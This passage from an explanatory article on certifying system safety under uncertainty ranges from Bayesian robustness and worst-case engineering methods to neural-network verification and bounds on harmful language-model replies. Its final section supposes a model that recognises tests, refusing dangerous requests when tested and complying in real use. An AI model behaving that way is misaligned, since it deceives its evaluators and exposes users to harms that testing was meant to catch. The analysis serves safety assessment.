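An obvious objection is that nobody would choose the second model above without knowing the reading in advance. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan reply that the worst prior in a set always depends on the data, so this objection would also rule out testing Bayesian conclusions by searching for the worst prior. This is a fair reply to someone who wants a guarantee over every nearby model, but it is less persuasive as a warning about ordinary use, where an analyst picks a model before seeing the data and would need very bad luck for it to have a gap in the wrong place.

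They also tried excluding strange models by requiring every scenario to give the data roughly the same probability, within a factor α of a reference value. For the footbridge, suppose the analyst is unsure of the average sag and requires only that it be 12 mm on average over the prior. Their formula then limits the posterior estimate of the failure probability to

1 / (1 + 4/α²).

If α is 1, the limit is 0.20, the same as without data. It rises to 0.50 when α is 2 and to 0.96 when α is 10. If the analyst knows the probability of each reading to within 10%, the permitted factors multiply across readings, so the limit is 0.63 after ten readings and almost 1 after fifty.

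When α is 1, the estimate is perfectly stable, but the analyst learns nothing because every scenario makes the data equally probable. Data can favour a scenario only if the scenarios give them different probabilities, and those differences also allow a badly chosen prior to distort the estimate. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan conclude that learning and robustness conflict. They also caution that bounds of this kind are not the only measure of robustness, and Owhadi and Scovel add in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) that the problem does not seem to be mainly a Bayesian one.

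### Measuring closeness differently

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, showed that the posterior is stable if the analyst measures changes suitably. He measures a change in the model by the change in the logarithm of the probability of the observed data, averaged over the prior. The two footbridge models are far apart by this measure, because the logarithm changes by about 21 for good bridges, which make up 99.9% of the prior. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how far the posterior can move.

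If only the prior changes, the posterior changes by at most 2/Z times as much, with both changes measured in total variation. Z is the average probability of the data under the prior, scaled so that the best possible fit is 1. For the bag of coins and ten heads, Z is about 0.011, so for a small change in the prior the theorem's bound is a factor of 186, while the actual factor is about eight. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) describes later uses of these results, including error bounds for posteriors approximated with a neural network.

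Sprungk's theorems and the brittleness theorems are compatible. Z shrinks as data accumulate, and Sprungk agrees that Bayesian inference becomes more sensitive as the data become more numerous or accurate. Whether inference is stable or brittle depends on how well the analyst knows the probability of the observed data, so inference can still be brittle when the model is nearly right overall.

### Treating the data as only roughly right

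Miller and Dunson (2015) offer a different remedy in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. They assume that the observed data are close, but not exactly equal, to what the model would have produced, and call the result a coarsened posterior. A narrow gap in the model then matters much less, because the analyst no longer relies on the probability of one exact reading.

Their example is a coin that is really fair, but whose recorded results contain small errors, so that 51% of them are heads. The analyst starts out 50% sure that the coin is fair and wants to tolerate errors of about two percentage points. Their formulas give these probabilities that the coin is fair:

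| Tosses, 51% recorded as heads | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% |

With enough tosses, a trivial recording error drives the ordinary posterior probability of a fair coin close to zero. The coarsened posterior stays stable under such an error but can still detect a large discrepancy. If 56% of a very long series of tosses are heads, the coarsened posterior probability that the coin is fair drops to about 0.3%.

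In practice, the analyst raises the probability of the data to a power below 1, which has the same effect as reducing the number of tosses. In this example, even an unlimited number of tosses has the effect of only 1,250. This is a serious limitation when failures are rare. With the same setting and a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible, no number of failure-free trials could establish with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.0024. To reach 10⁻⁹, the analyst would have to assume that the records are almost perfect, and would then lose the protection against imperfect records.

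Lai et al. (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, found that coarsening works well in many cases but can fail in simple ones, and noted that it has no formal guarantee of correctness. It can also be slow, because the analyst may have to repeat a long computation dozens of times to decide how much error to tolerate.

### Optimising over priors

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a Bayesian calculation with a search for the worst case. Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed it for safety-critical software that has run without failing. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, rather than a complete prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The method uses the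 test record to update every prior that fits this statement, then reports the least favourable result.

Suppose the footbridge's owner is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.001, and the bridge then goes a number of random days without failing. As in the seesaw puzzle, the worst prior concentrates on a few values. After 1,000 days, this prior puts 90% of its weight on exactly 0.001 and 10% on about 0.002. The table gives the highest probability of failure on the next day, first with this information alone and then when the owner is also 50% confident that the bridge cannot fail.

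| Days without a failure | 90% confident of at most 0.001 | Also 50% confident that it cannot fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00002 |

In the first column, the early days lower the result a great deal, but it can never fall below 0.001, because nothing the owner has stated rules out a failure probability of exactly that size. In the second column it keeps falling, because a long record without failures favours a bridge that cannot fail over one that fails once in 1,000 days. The owner would need a good reason for the added 50%, such as a physical limit on how far the deck can sag.

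Assessors can use the same approach to find the smallest probability that a system will get through its next m runs, given strong prior evidence and n successful runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work by Strigini and Povyakalo that does this. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor specifies more of the prior. With no prior information, the worst prior can put all its weight on the worst scenario that could have produced the record, much as optimal uncertainty quantification does.

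The brittleness theorems do not apply to this search, even though it considers infinitely many priors. Each trial has only two outcomes, failure or no failure, and the failure probability determines how probable each one is, so no prior can exclude just a narrow range of values around the data. This stability requires the assessor to discard everything else the trials recorded, so a day when the deck sagged by 59 mm counts the same as a day when it didn't move.

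## How does it compare with deterministic worst-case methods?

In a deterministic worst-case analysis, the engineer states a range for each input, and the system passes only if no combination of inputs within those ranges, however rare, makes it fail. The analysis needs neither random trials nor a prior.

Optimal uncertainty quantification gives the same result as a deterministic worst-case method when the engineer knows only the response function and the input ranges. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 1 if any allowed input causes failure, because that input might always occur, and 0 if none does. The results can differ when the engineer also knows something about the probability distribution of the inputs, such as its mean, and tolerates a failure probability above zero.

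A system that fails the deterministic test isn't necessarily unsafe, because the test shows only that failure is possible. If some allowed inputs are harmless, the system might only ever receive those. The lower bound on the probability of failure is then 0, and the verdict is indeterminate.

### Searching for the worst load

Structural engineers call this kind of search anti-optimisation. *Structural design under bounded uncertainty* (Elishakoff, Haftka and Fang, 1994) proposed it for structures whose loads have known limits but no reliable probabilities. An inner search finds the worst load for a given design, and an outer search looks for the best design that withstands its worst load.

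If the structure responds in proportion to its loads, the inner search only has to check the corners, where each load is at its highest or lowest value. Elishakoff and colleagues used a frame of ten bars to show that setting every load to its maximum can miss the worst case. The same can happen on a footbridge with a pier in the middle, where a crowd on one span slightly lifts the other. If 500 people on the left span make it sag by 50 mm, and 500 on the right span raise the left span by 15 mm, the left span sags by only 35 mm when the bridge is full, but by 50 mm when the right half is empty.

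If each of twenty loads can vary between a minimum and a maximum, there are more than a million corners, or combinations of those extremes. Takewaki's *Towards narrowing unexpected issues in future earthquakes* describes a shortcut that ignores how the inputs interact. It reduces the number of calculations for N inputs from 2ᴺ to 2N, which is 40 for twenty loads, but can make the answer less accurate. If the response rises and then falls as an input increases, the worst case may not be at a corner, and finding it takes much more computation.

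### The worst earthquake

Critical excitation applies the same idea to earthquakes. Takewaki traces it to a 1970 proposal by the engineer R. F. Drenick for "model-free" design. The designer sets a limit on the overall strength of the shaking to consider, then finds the ground motion within that limit that affects the building most, rather than choosing a typical earthquake. This motion is roughly a steady back-and-forth at the building's natural frequency, like pushing a swing in time.

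Drenick distrusted calculated failure probabilities because data on the tails of distributions are scarce. According to Owhadi and colleagues, *Optimization and anti-optimization of structures under uncertainty*, a book covering 20 years of work in the field, similarly warns that strong assumptions about probabilities can lead to "garbage in, garbage out" when the tolerance is small.

But Drenick conceded that designing for the critical earthquake could be "far too pessimistic to be practical". He and others later considered only combinations of recorded ground motions, an approach called subcritical excitation. This gives milder worst cases, but they depend on the available records. In the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, most ground motions recorded along the nearby coast lasted more than two minutes, and in some places the waves came in two or more separate groups. Adding shorter records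 that all start at the same moment could not have produced such a long motion.

The deterministic approach doesn't always lead to a more cautious design. Zingales and Elishakoff (2000), in *Anti-Optimization versus Probability in an Applied Mechanics Problem*, found that it gave the same design as a more complicated probabilistic analysis in one mechanics problem with several uncertain inputs. We would expect this when a design must almost never fail, because if every load within the ranges can occur, the design has to withstand very nearly the worst one, whatever the probabilities.

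### Ten inputs that rarely go wrong together

The two approaches differ most when failure requires many inputs to be bad at once. Suppose a footbridge has ten sections. The load on each varies between 0 (empty) and 1 (full) and averages 0.5, and the bridge fails if the loads add up to 9 or more. If every section is full, the total is 10, so the bridge fails the deterministic test.

Now suppose the engineer uses the averages but doesn't know how the loads are related. The total load averages 5, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 9 with a probability of at most 5/9, or about 56%. This bound is optimal because the probability is exactly 5/9 if every section carries a load of 0.9 on five days in nine and the bridge is empty on the other four.

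If the loads are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much lower bound. The failure threshold is 4 above the average, and each of the ten loads has a range of 1, so the failure probability is at most

exp(−2 × 4² / 10) ≈ 4.1%.

The optimal bound may be lower still, but it can't be below 1.1%. If a fair coin flip decides whether each section is full or empty, at least nine are full in 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

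| What the engineer knows | Optimal upper bound | Verdict with a tolerance of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 100% | Indeterminate |
| Ranges and independence | 100% | Indeterminate |
| Ranges and averages | 56% | Indeterminate |
| Ranges, averages and independence | Between 1.1% and 4.1% | Safe |

The lower bound is zero in every row, because every section might always be half full.

Independence does most of the work in this example, but only in combination with the averages. On its own it changes nothing, because ten sections that are always full are also independent. (A load that never changes tells us nothing about the others.)

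Knowing the response function matters much less here. If the engineer knows only that the response averages 5 and that each section alone can change it by at most 1, and not that the loads add up, the upper bound without independence rises from 56% to 60%, while McDiarmid's inequality still gives 4.1% with independence.

The effect of independence grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the bridge has 100 sections and fails at a total load of 90. It still does not pass the deterministic test, and the bound on its failure probability without independence is still 56%. With independence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability below one in 70 trillion, far under aviation's tolerance of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

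Owhadi and colleagues criticise deterministic methods for ignoring how improbable it is that many independent or weakly related inputs "conspire to produce a failure event". They suggest that weak assumptions about probabilities can give reliable and practical bounds. The example supports this, but it also shows how much a certificate can depend on one assumption.

### When one cause moves every input

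Suppose a stadium crowd fills all 100 sections at once on one day in 10,000. The failure probability is then at least one in 10,000, several billion times the bound that assumed independence. If each section is full or empty at random on all other days, the correlation between any two sections is only about 0.0001. An engineer who checked the sections in pairs would almost certainly not detect it.

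US aviation rules address this danger. The *System safety* rule for aircraft wiring in the Code of Federal Regulations adds a deterministic test to the probabilistic one by requiring that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. In a proposed rule, the FAA defined a single failure to include any set of occurrences that "cannot be shown to be independent", such as failures with a common cause. Under that definition, a designer can't multiply the probabilities of two faults just because nobody has found a link between them.

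Independence may also help less than expected if other parts of the problem are unknown. For the electrical tower, Owhadi and colleagues found an upper bound of 63.1% on the probability of failure in an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 at a distance of 25 km, even with independent impulses. The rock had not been surveyed, so in the worst scenario it could concentrate the shaking at the frequencies where the tower sways most. The bound is lower than the 100% a deterministic analysis would imply, but far too high to certify a tower.

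### When the deterministic method is the right one

The deterministic test is the right choice when an adversary can choose the inputs. A saboteur who knows that a full bridge fails can fill all ten sections, even if they are independent in normal use and rarely full together. For the same reason, formal verification of neural networks often checks every input in a region, however improbable.

Worst-case analysis is also appropriate when no failure is acceptable. Knowing the average load rarely helps in that case, because an input that causes failure usually remains possible.

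Worst-case analysis is worth trying first. If a system passes, the result holds for every input distribution within the ranges and for any dependence between the inputs. The system then needs no further analysis of probabilities, as with the detonator whose supply always exceeds the voltage it needs.

The ranges are often the weak point. A detonator's voltage may have a hard limit, but a crowd or an earthquake usually has no obvious maximum size. An engineer who leaves out a crowd of 2,000 because it "would never happen" is judging its probability without stating a number.

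Info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, doesn't fix the ranges in advance. The engineer starts from a nominal value for each input and finds how far the inputs can depart from it before the system might fail. Suppose the load on each of the bridge's ten sections can differ from 0.5 by up to α. The total is then at most 5 + 10α, which reaches 9 when α is 0.4. The bridge therefore passes if every load stays below 0.9, which the owner might be able to enforce. The theory doesn't give the probability that a load will go higher.

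### Intervals and probability boxes

Interval analysis gives the lowest and highest possible response when each input has a known range. For the ten sections, the total load is between 0 and 10. Zingales and Elishakoff treat interval analysis as a special case of anti-optimisation. Simple interval arithmetic can overstate the range if an input appears more than once in a formula. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, although the answer is always 0.

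A probability box, or p-box, adds partial information about probabilities. Its two curves give the lowest and highest probability that an input is at or below each value. A p-box leads to the same result as interval analysis if the engineer knows only the input's range, and its two curves coincide if the engineer knows the exact distribution.

The load on one section of the bridge ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so the probability that it is at least 0.9 is at most 56%. The p-box records a limit like this for every load. But a distribution that reached all of these upper limits at once would have an average of about 0.85, not 0.5. The p-box therefore includes distributions that the original information rules out, and an analyst who passes on only the two curves may get looser bounds. Some versions avoid part of this loss by keeping the average as a separate constraint.

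To combine several p-boxes, the analyst must also say whether the inputs are independent or have an unknown dependence. The results under these two assumptions can differ as much as in the example with ten sections.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization is the method most similar to optimal uncertainty quantification. It is used to make decisions, such as how much stock to order or how thick to make a beam. For each option, the analyst finds the allowed input distribution that gives the highest expected loss, then picks the option for which this worst expected loss is lowest. The allowed distributions form an ambiguity set, which corresponds to an information set with a known response function.

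The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958, when he studied how much stock a seller should order if only the mean and variance of demand are known. The survey explains that the deterministic version, robust optimization, can be too conservative because it treats every allowed input alike. Distributionally robust optimization also considers the worst case, but over distributions instead of single inputs.

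If the decision is fixed and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the worst expected loss is the upper bound on the failure probability, so the mathematics is the same as for certification. Hanasusanto and colleagues treat design as a more ambitious problem than certification. A designer might look for the cheapest footbridge whose failure probability stays within the tolerance for every distribution in the set.

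Many ambiguity sets contain all distributions within a certain distance of past data. The Wasserstein distance, a common choice, measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. As more data arrive, the analyst can shrink the set. This works well if the data come from operating conditions, but if they come from tests, the allowed distance has to be large enough to cover any change between the tests and operation.

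Independence can also make the worst failure probability hard to compute. Hanasusanto and colleagues proved that finding it with independent inputs is NP-hard in general, even if no averages are known. If only the ranges are known, the problem is easy because it reduces to a deterministic check.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs that are independent and share the same unknown distribution. One example has two inputs whose average square is at most ρ, and the loss is half the square of the difference between them. The expected loss is at most ρ if the inputs are independent, but could reach 2ρ if they aren't, because one input could always be the negative of the other.

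Kharitenko and colleagues approach the harder, independent problem by solving a series of easier ones. Each gives an upper bound on the risk that is at least as tight as the one before, so stopping early can overstate the risk but not understate it. They prove that the bounds converge to the right answer if the loss is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at failure generally isn't concave, so the proof doesn't cover most certification problems.

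| Method | What the search varies | Usual purpose | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-optimisation and critical excitation | Loads and sometimes properties of the structure | Choose a design | None |
| Interval analysis | Inputs within their ranges | Find the range of the response | None |
| Probability boxes | Input distributions between two curves | Carry uncertainty through a calculation | Upper and lower |
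| Distributionally robust optimization | Input distributions | Choose a decision | Usually upper only |
| Optimal uncertainty quantification | Input distributions and, if necessary, response functions | Certify a system | Upper and lower |

Choosing a cautious design usually requires only the upper bound, but classifying a system as safe, unsafe or indeterminate also requires the lower bound. The survey describes versions of distributionally robust optimization that use the best-case distribution instead of the worst-case one, but they are applied mainly in statistics and machine learning.

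The full method can also search over response functions, as it did for the steel ball when only the oscillations were known. But Han and colleagues assume a known response function in their convex version, which makes it very close to distributionally robust optimization.

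## Can it certify neural networks and other AI systems?

Most researchers who certify neural networks never mention optimal uncertainty quantification, but many of them solve the same kind of problem under names such as distributional robustness and formal verification. They write down what they know about a network and the inputs it will receive, then calculate how often it could fail. In deep learning, "uncertainty quantification" usually means something else. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) mainly surveys methods that estimate how confident a network should be in each prediction, not methods that bound how often it fails.

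One advantage of a trained network over a footbridge is that its response function is an explicit calculation, so anyone who has the network can find its output for any input. But the calculation may involve billions of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive.

### A bound that works for any network

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, run the network on labelled test examples and record how often it is wrong, without analysing the network itself. They then bound its error rate under any input distribution within a stated distance, ρ, of the test distribution.

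They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of input i in the tests and in use, the distance H satisfies

H² = 1 − (√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …).

In the footbridge example, the distance is 0.1 if match days rise from one day in 100 to about one in 17, and 0.26 if they rise to one in five.

Let e be the error rate in the tests, and let s = ρ²(2 − ρ²). The upper and lower bounds on the error rate in use are

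e + s(1 − 2e) ± 2√(s(1 − s) × e(1 − e)).

With a test error of 5% and a distance of 0.1, s is 0.0199 and the formula gives 0.050 + 0.018 ± 0.061. The error rate in use can therefore be as high as 12.9% or as low as 0.7%. The verdict is safe if the tolerated error rate is 15%, indeterminate if it is 10% and unsafe if it is 0.5%.

These bounds are optimal for a simple count of errors, although Weber and colleagues don't use the term. In the worst case, every input the network gets wrong becomes 2.6 times as common, and every other input becomes 8% rarer. That distribution is exactly 0.1 away from the test distribution and has an error rate of 12.9%. Changing the relative frequencies within either group would use up some of the distance without adding errors.

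| Distance, ρ | Lower bound, 5% test error | Upper bound, 5% test error | Upper bound, no test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 23.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 66.0% | 43.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Even if a network never errs on the test distribution, the upper bound on its error rate in use is 2% at a distance of 0.1, because 2% of the inputs in use could be of a kind that never occurs in the tests, and the network might get all of them wrong. To lower this bound to one in a million, the analyst would have to know that the distance is below about 0.0007.

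If the inputs in use don't overlap with the test inputs at all, the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee. For a network with a 5% test error, the upper bound on its error already reaches 100% at a distance of 0.88.

### How far is use from the tests?

The certificate is only as reliable as the stated distance, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating that distance from data as largely an open problem. One obstacle is that any finite sample is at distance 1 from a continuous distribution, so directly comparing two sets of examples is uninformative. For this reason, *ODD* (2025), which estimates a network's error on new data without knowing the right answers, uses a different approach. Its estimates aren't fully reliable either, since in a small set of cases they violated their stated limit more often than the method allows.

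The distance also doesn't show what kind of change took place. After the second team moved in, the footbridge's true failure probability was one in 500. An analyst who knew only the old figure of one in 10,000 and the distance of 0.26 would get an upper bound of 13.3%, about 67 times the true value. The bound is this high because it has to allow for the possibility that the bridge fails on all the new days.

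The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the inputs are independent, each follows a bell curve, and each average moves by half a standard deviation. With one input, the distance is 0.18, and a network with a 5% test error has an upper bound of 21% on its error after the shift. With 100 inputs, the distance is 0.98 and the bound is 100%. A small photograph has thousands of pixels, so a slight change in lighting could have the same effect.

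The test error is an estimate too. Weber and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality and a similar bound on the variance. With 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, their steps raise the upper bound from 12.9% to 15.3%, which changes the verdict at a tolerance of 15% from safe to indeterminate. For a simple count of errors, an exact calculation does better and gives about 13.7%. (Their printed formula for finite samples omits a term. At a distance of zero it returns the measured error rate with no allowance for luck, so the 15.3% comes from the steps in their appendix.)

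### Results on large networks

Because the calculation needs only test results, it takes little more computation than running the tests. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier with about 66 million adjustable weights, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They reported the first bounds below the trivial 100% for a problem of that size. They also certified two language networks, one that classified restaurant and shop reviews and one that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

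To check the bounds, they randomly changed how common each class was 100,000 times, using a set of small photographs and the reviews. Every measured error rate lay within the bounds, usually with a clear gap. Random changes rarely hit the worst case, so this gap is weak evidence of how cautious the bounds are.

Another test came much closer to the worst case. In the training images, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the network learned to separate the two groups perfectly. The test images had the colours swapped. If 10% of the images in use have swapped colours, the distance is 0.23 and the upper bound for a network with no test errors is exactly 10%. A network that relied on colour alone would get all of those images wrong and reach the bound, so the worst distribution can be quite an ordinary one.

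Earlier certificates based on the Wasserstein distance need a limit on how sharply the network's output or its slope can change, which is hard to compute for a large network. For a fair comparison, Weber and colleagues had to use networks with layers only a few neurons wide, and even on these the older bounds loosened as the networks grew.

Others have since used the bound for different kinds of network. *C-RAG* (2024) applies it to language models that look up documents before they answer. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a Hellinger bound on networks that forecast from a series of measurements, and found that the bound became infinite beyond a certain shift. The forecast error also increased, by about 0.05 kilowatts for small shifts and 2.7 kilowatts for extreme ones.

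### Using the network's weights

A black-box bound does not use anything the analyst could learn by examining the network. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses the network's weights to bound the tail risk over every input distribution with a given mean and covariance. The tail risk is the average outcome in the worst share ε of cases, and the covariance describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together.

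A simple example without a network is a quantity with a known mean and standard deviation. If it follows a bell curve, the worst 5% of cases average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Across all distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, that average can be as high as 4.4.

Tail risk reflects how bad failures are as well as how common. Bounding it also bounds the failure probability, because if more than 5% of cases exceeded a safety limit, the average of the worst 5% would exceed it too. A network that passes Kishida's test at 5% therefore has a failure probability of at most 5% under every distribution in the set.

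Kishida makes the test computable by replacing each neuron with inequalities that its input and output must satisfy. This makes the problem convex but allows behaviour that the real network cannot produce. The test therefore never passes an unsafe network, but it may fail a safe one. The calculation uses a square matrix with a row for every input and every neuron, so a network with 1,000 inputs and neurons in total needs about a million entries. One demonstration uses a controller for a system whose state is just two numbers.

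*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the input distribution is known, so the only difficulty is computing the failure probability. Many networks use a neuron called a ReLU, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions with flat sides, and its output is a linear function within each region. Kofnov and colleagues add up the probability region by region. For other kinds of neuron, they build one ReLU network whose output is always above the original's and another whose output is always below it. These networks give upper and lower bounds on the failure probability that can be made as close as the analyst likes.

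One of their examples is a three-layer network with 12 neurons that identifies the species of an iris from the length and width of a sepal. They also used data sets on wine and diabetes. In several places, estimates from large random samples fell outside the guaranteed bounds. But the number of regions can grow roughly as the width of the widest layer raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For three layers of ten neurons, that is about a million regions with two inputs and 10³⁰ with ten.

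### Searching where networks disagree

When the system is a simulated robot rather than a network alone, there may be no formula for its performance. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, 2023) train several networks to predict the robot's performance from its starting state. The range between the lowest and highest predictions tends to be widest where there are few data.

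1. Find the starting state where the networks disagree most.
2. Run the simulator from states near it.
3. Retrain the networks with the new results, and repeat.
4. Find the lowest predicted performance anywhere in the explored regions, and subtract a margin for error.

The verification program Sherlock does the searches in steps 1 and 4 exactly, so they cannot stop at a lower peak as the searches for the steel ball did. The guarantee covers every distribution in which a share 1 − α of cases comes from a known mixture of the explored regions and the remaining α comes from anywhere. If any starting state leads to failure, the highest failure probability among these distributions is at least α.

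Dutta and colleagues tried the approach on ten simulated control tasks. They report that the guarantees held in practice and were more robust to changes in the inputs than those from conformal prediction. But the margin in step 4 is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate. Other things being equal, it is 10,000 times wider for a rate of one in a million than for one in 100, so the approach is not suited to very rare failures.

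### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification, a deterministic worst-case method, tries to prove that no input in a given region makes the network break a stated rule. Usually the region contains all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the rule is that the network gives them all the same label.

The simplest technique is interval arithmetic, applied layer by layer. It ignores the links between numbers that depend on the same input, so it can overstate the range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs where the computed range is twice as wide as the true one. Better techniques account for these links, and if the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

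A program may return "unknown" because it ran out of time or relied on loose bounds, in which case more computation could settle the question. An indeterminate verdict would remain after any amount of computation, because the available information is consistent with the system being either safe or unsafe.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) judged verification "orders of magnitude behind" the leading image-recognition networks of the time. Researchers mostly measured progress on datasets of small images, and even small networks for these could be hard to verify. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of times the verification program has to split the problem.

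By June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin had verified larger networks by splitting the calculation between two processors. One network had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, or about a billion weights. Splitting the work cut peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But depth is a bigger obstacle than width. When they split a six-layer network with 256 neurons per layer in the same way, the bounds were still valid but far looser, differing by more than 700 units from those computed on one processor.

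A second way of sharing the work saved less memory but left the bounds unchanged. They used it to complete a proof for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, a kind of problem that the National Academies had called difficult the year before.

| Approach | What it assumes about the inputs | What it needs from the network | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | Within a stated distance of the tests | Test results only | 66 million weights |
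| Kishida | Known mean and covariance | Every weight | Controller for a two-number state |
| Kofnov and colleagues | Known distribution | Every weight | 12 neurons |
| Dutta and colleagues | Mostly from explored regions | Simulator runs | Ten control tasks |
| Vorobyov and Ilyushin | Within a stated region | Every weight | About a billion weights in one hidden layer |

Even a complete proof may provide little assurance about novel inputs. Small changes to pixels are a reasonable model of tampering, but the National Academies point out that these changes often cannot represent a change in the weather. One proposal is to train a second network to generate weather changes and then verify the original network against them. The proof would then depend on the second network producing realistic weather.

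### What would count as an input to a language model?

For a footbridge, the analyst can list the inputs and give each a range. The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and real prompts are often much longer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt, because the model might fail on any prompt left untested.

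For the aluminium plates, a limit on how fast the response could change allowed conclusions about untested inputs. This is much harder for language, where adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, training a model to obey such a limit everywhere makes it less accurate and still gives only weak certificates. Proofs are more practical for narrow sets of prompts that a formal grammar can describe, such as commands in a fixed format.

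### What would count as a failure?

Deciding whether an AI system's reply is harmful takes judgement, whereas a bridge's 60 mm sag is easy to check. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that formal methods require a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that anyone who had one would probably not need a neural network.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The definition of harm comes from an oracle that labels each reply as harmful or harmless. The oracle could be a list of banned words, another network or a human moderator.

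A language model generates a reply one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a reply's opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the first five tokens of a harmful reply have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.1. The product is one in a million. Nazeri and colleagues assume that a reply stays harmful whatever comes next, so the failure probability for this prompt is at least one in a million. If the search finds a different harmful opening with a probability of 0.4 in a million, the lower bound rises to 1.4 in a million. If the tolerance is one in a million, the verdict is then unsafe.

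Random sampling would need about a million replies, on average, to produce the first of these openings once. Nazeri and colleagues find such openings faster. They compare the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless replies, then steer the search towards the harmful pattern. The steering doesn't have to be reliable, because the bound adds up the model's own probabilities for whatever the search finds. Other work, such as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates rare harms efficiently, but Nazeri and colleagues class such estimates as empirical, with no guarantee of accuracy.

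Here the lower bound is more informative than the upper bound, whereas in most of the engineering examples it was zero. The upper bound still comes from random sampling, and if 1,000 sampled replies are all harmless, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 0.5%. The method can therefore prove a model unsafe for a prompt much more easily than prove it safe, and neither bound applies to any other prompt.

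A system that rarely fails can still produce many failures if it answers enough queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the estimated failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents. It collected 9,000 replies from each model, using 90 prompts. If none of a model's replies were harmful, its average failure probability on those prompts could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion similar queries would produce about 330,000 harmful replies. The study also recalculates the figures under different definitions of failure, which is sensible when the definition is a matter of judgement.

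### What if a model can recognise a test?

It is hard to judge how much the prompts a model receives in use differ from those it was tested on, because prompts that look alike to a person can have quite different effects. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a confidence threshold, below which the model declines to answer, to keep the risk of error at or below 10%. Rewording the prompts in formal academic language left the risk within that limit, at 7.8%, but asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 20.3%.

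A model that recognised when it was being tested would be a much harder case. Suppose it refuses a dangerous request whenever something suggests a test, and complies otherwise. The same request can then get two responses, so no single function of the request can describe the model's behaviour. The crowd marching in step poses the same problem, because the sag depends on a variable that nobody declared.

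The analyst could restore a single response function by declaring the missing variable, which is whatever the model takes as a sign of a test. But that variable would have one value in every test and another in every real use, so the two sets of inputs would not overlap and the Hellinger distance would be 1. Even after a million tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability would still be 100%. To lower it, the analyst would have to make some tests indistinguishable from real use, or find evidence about the model's behaviour other than its answers in tests.

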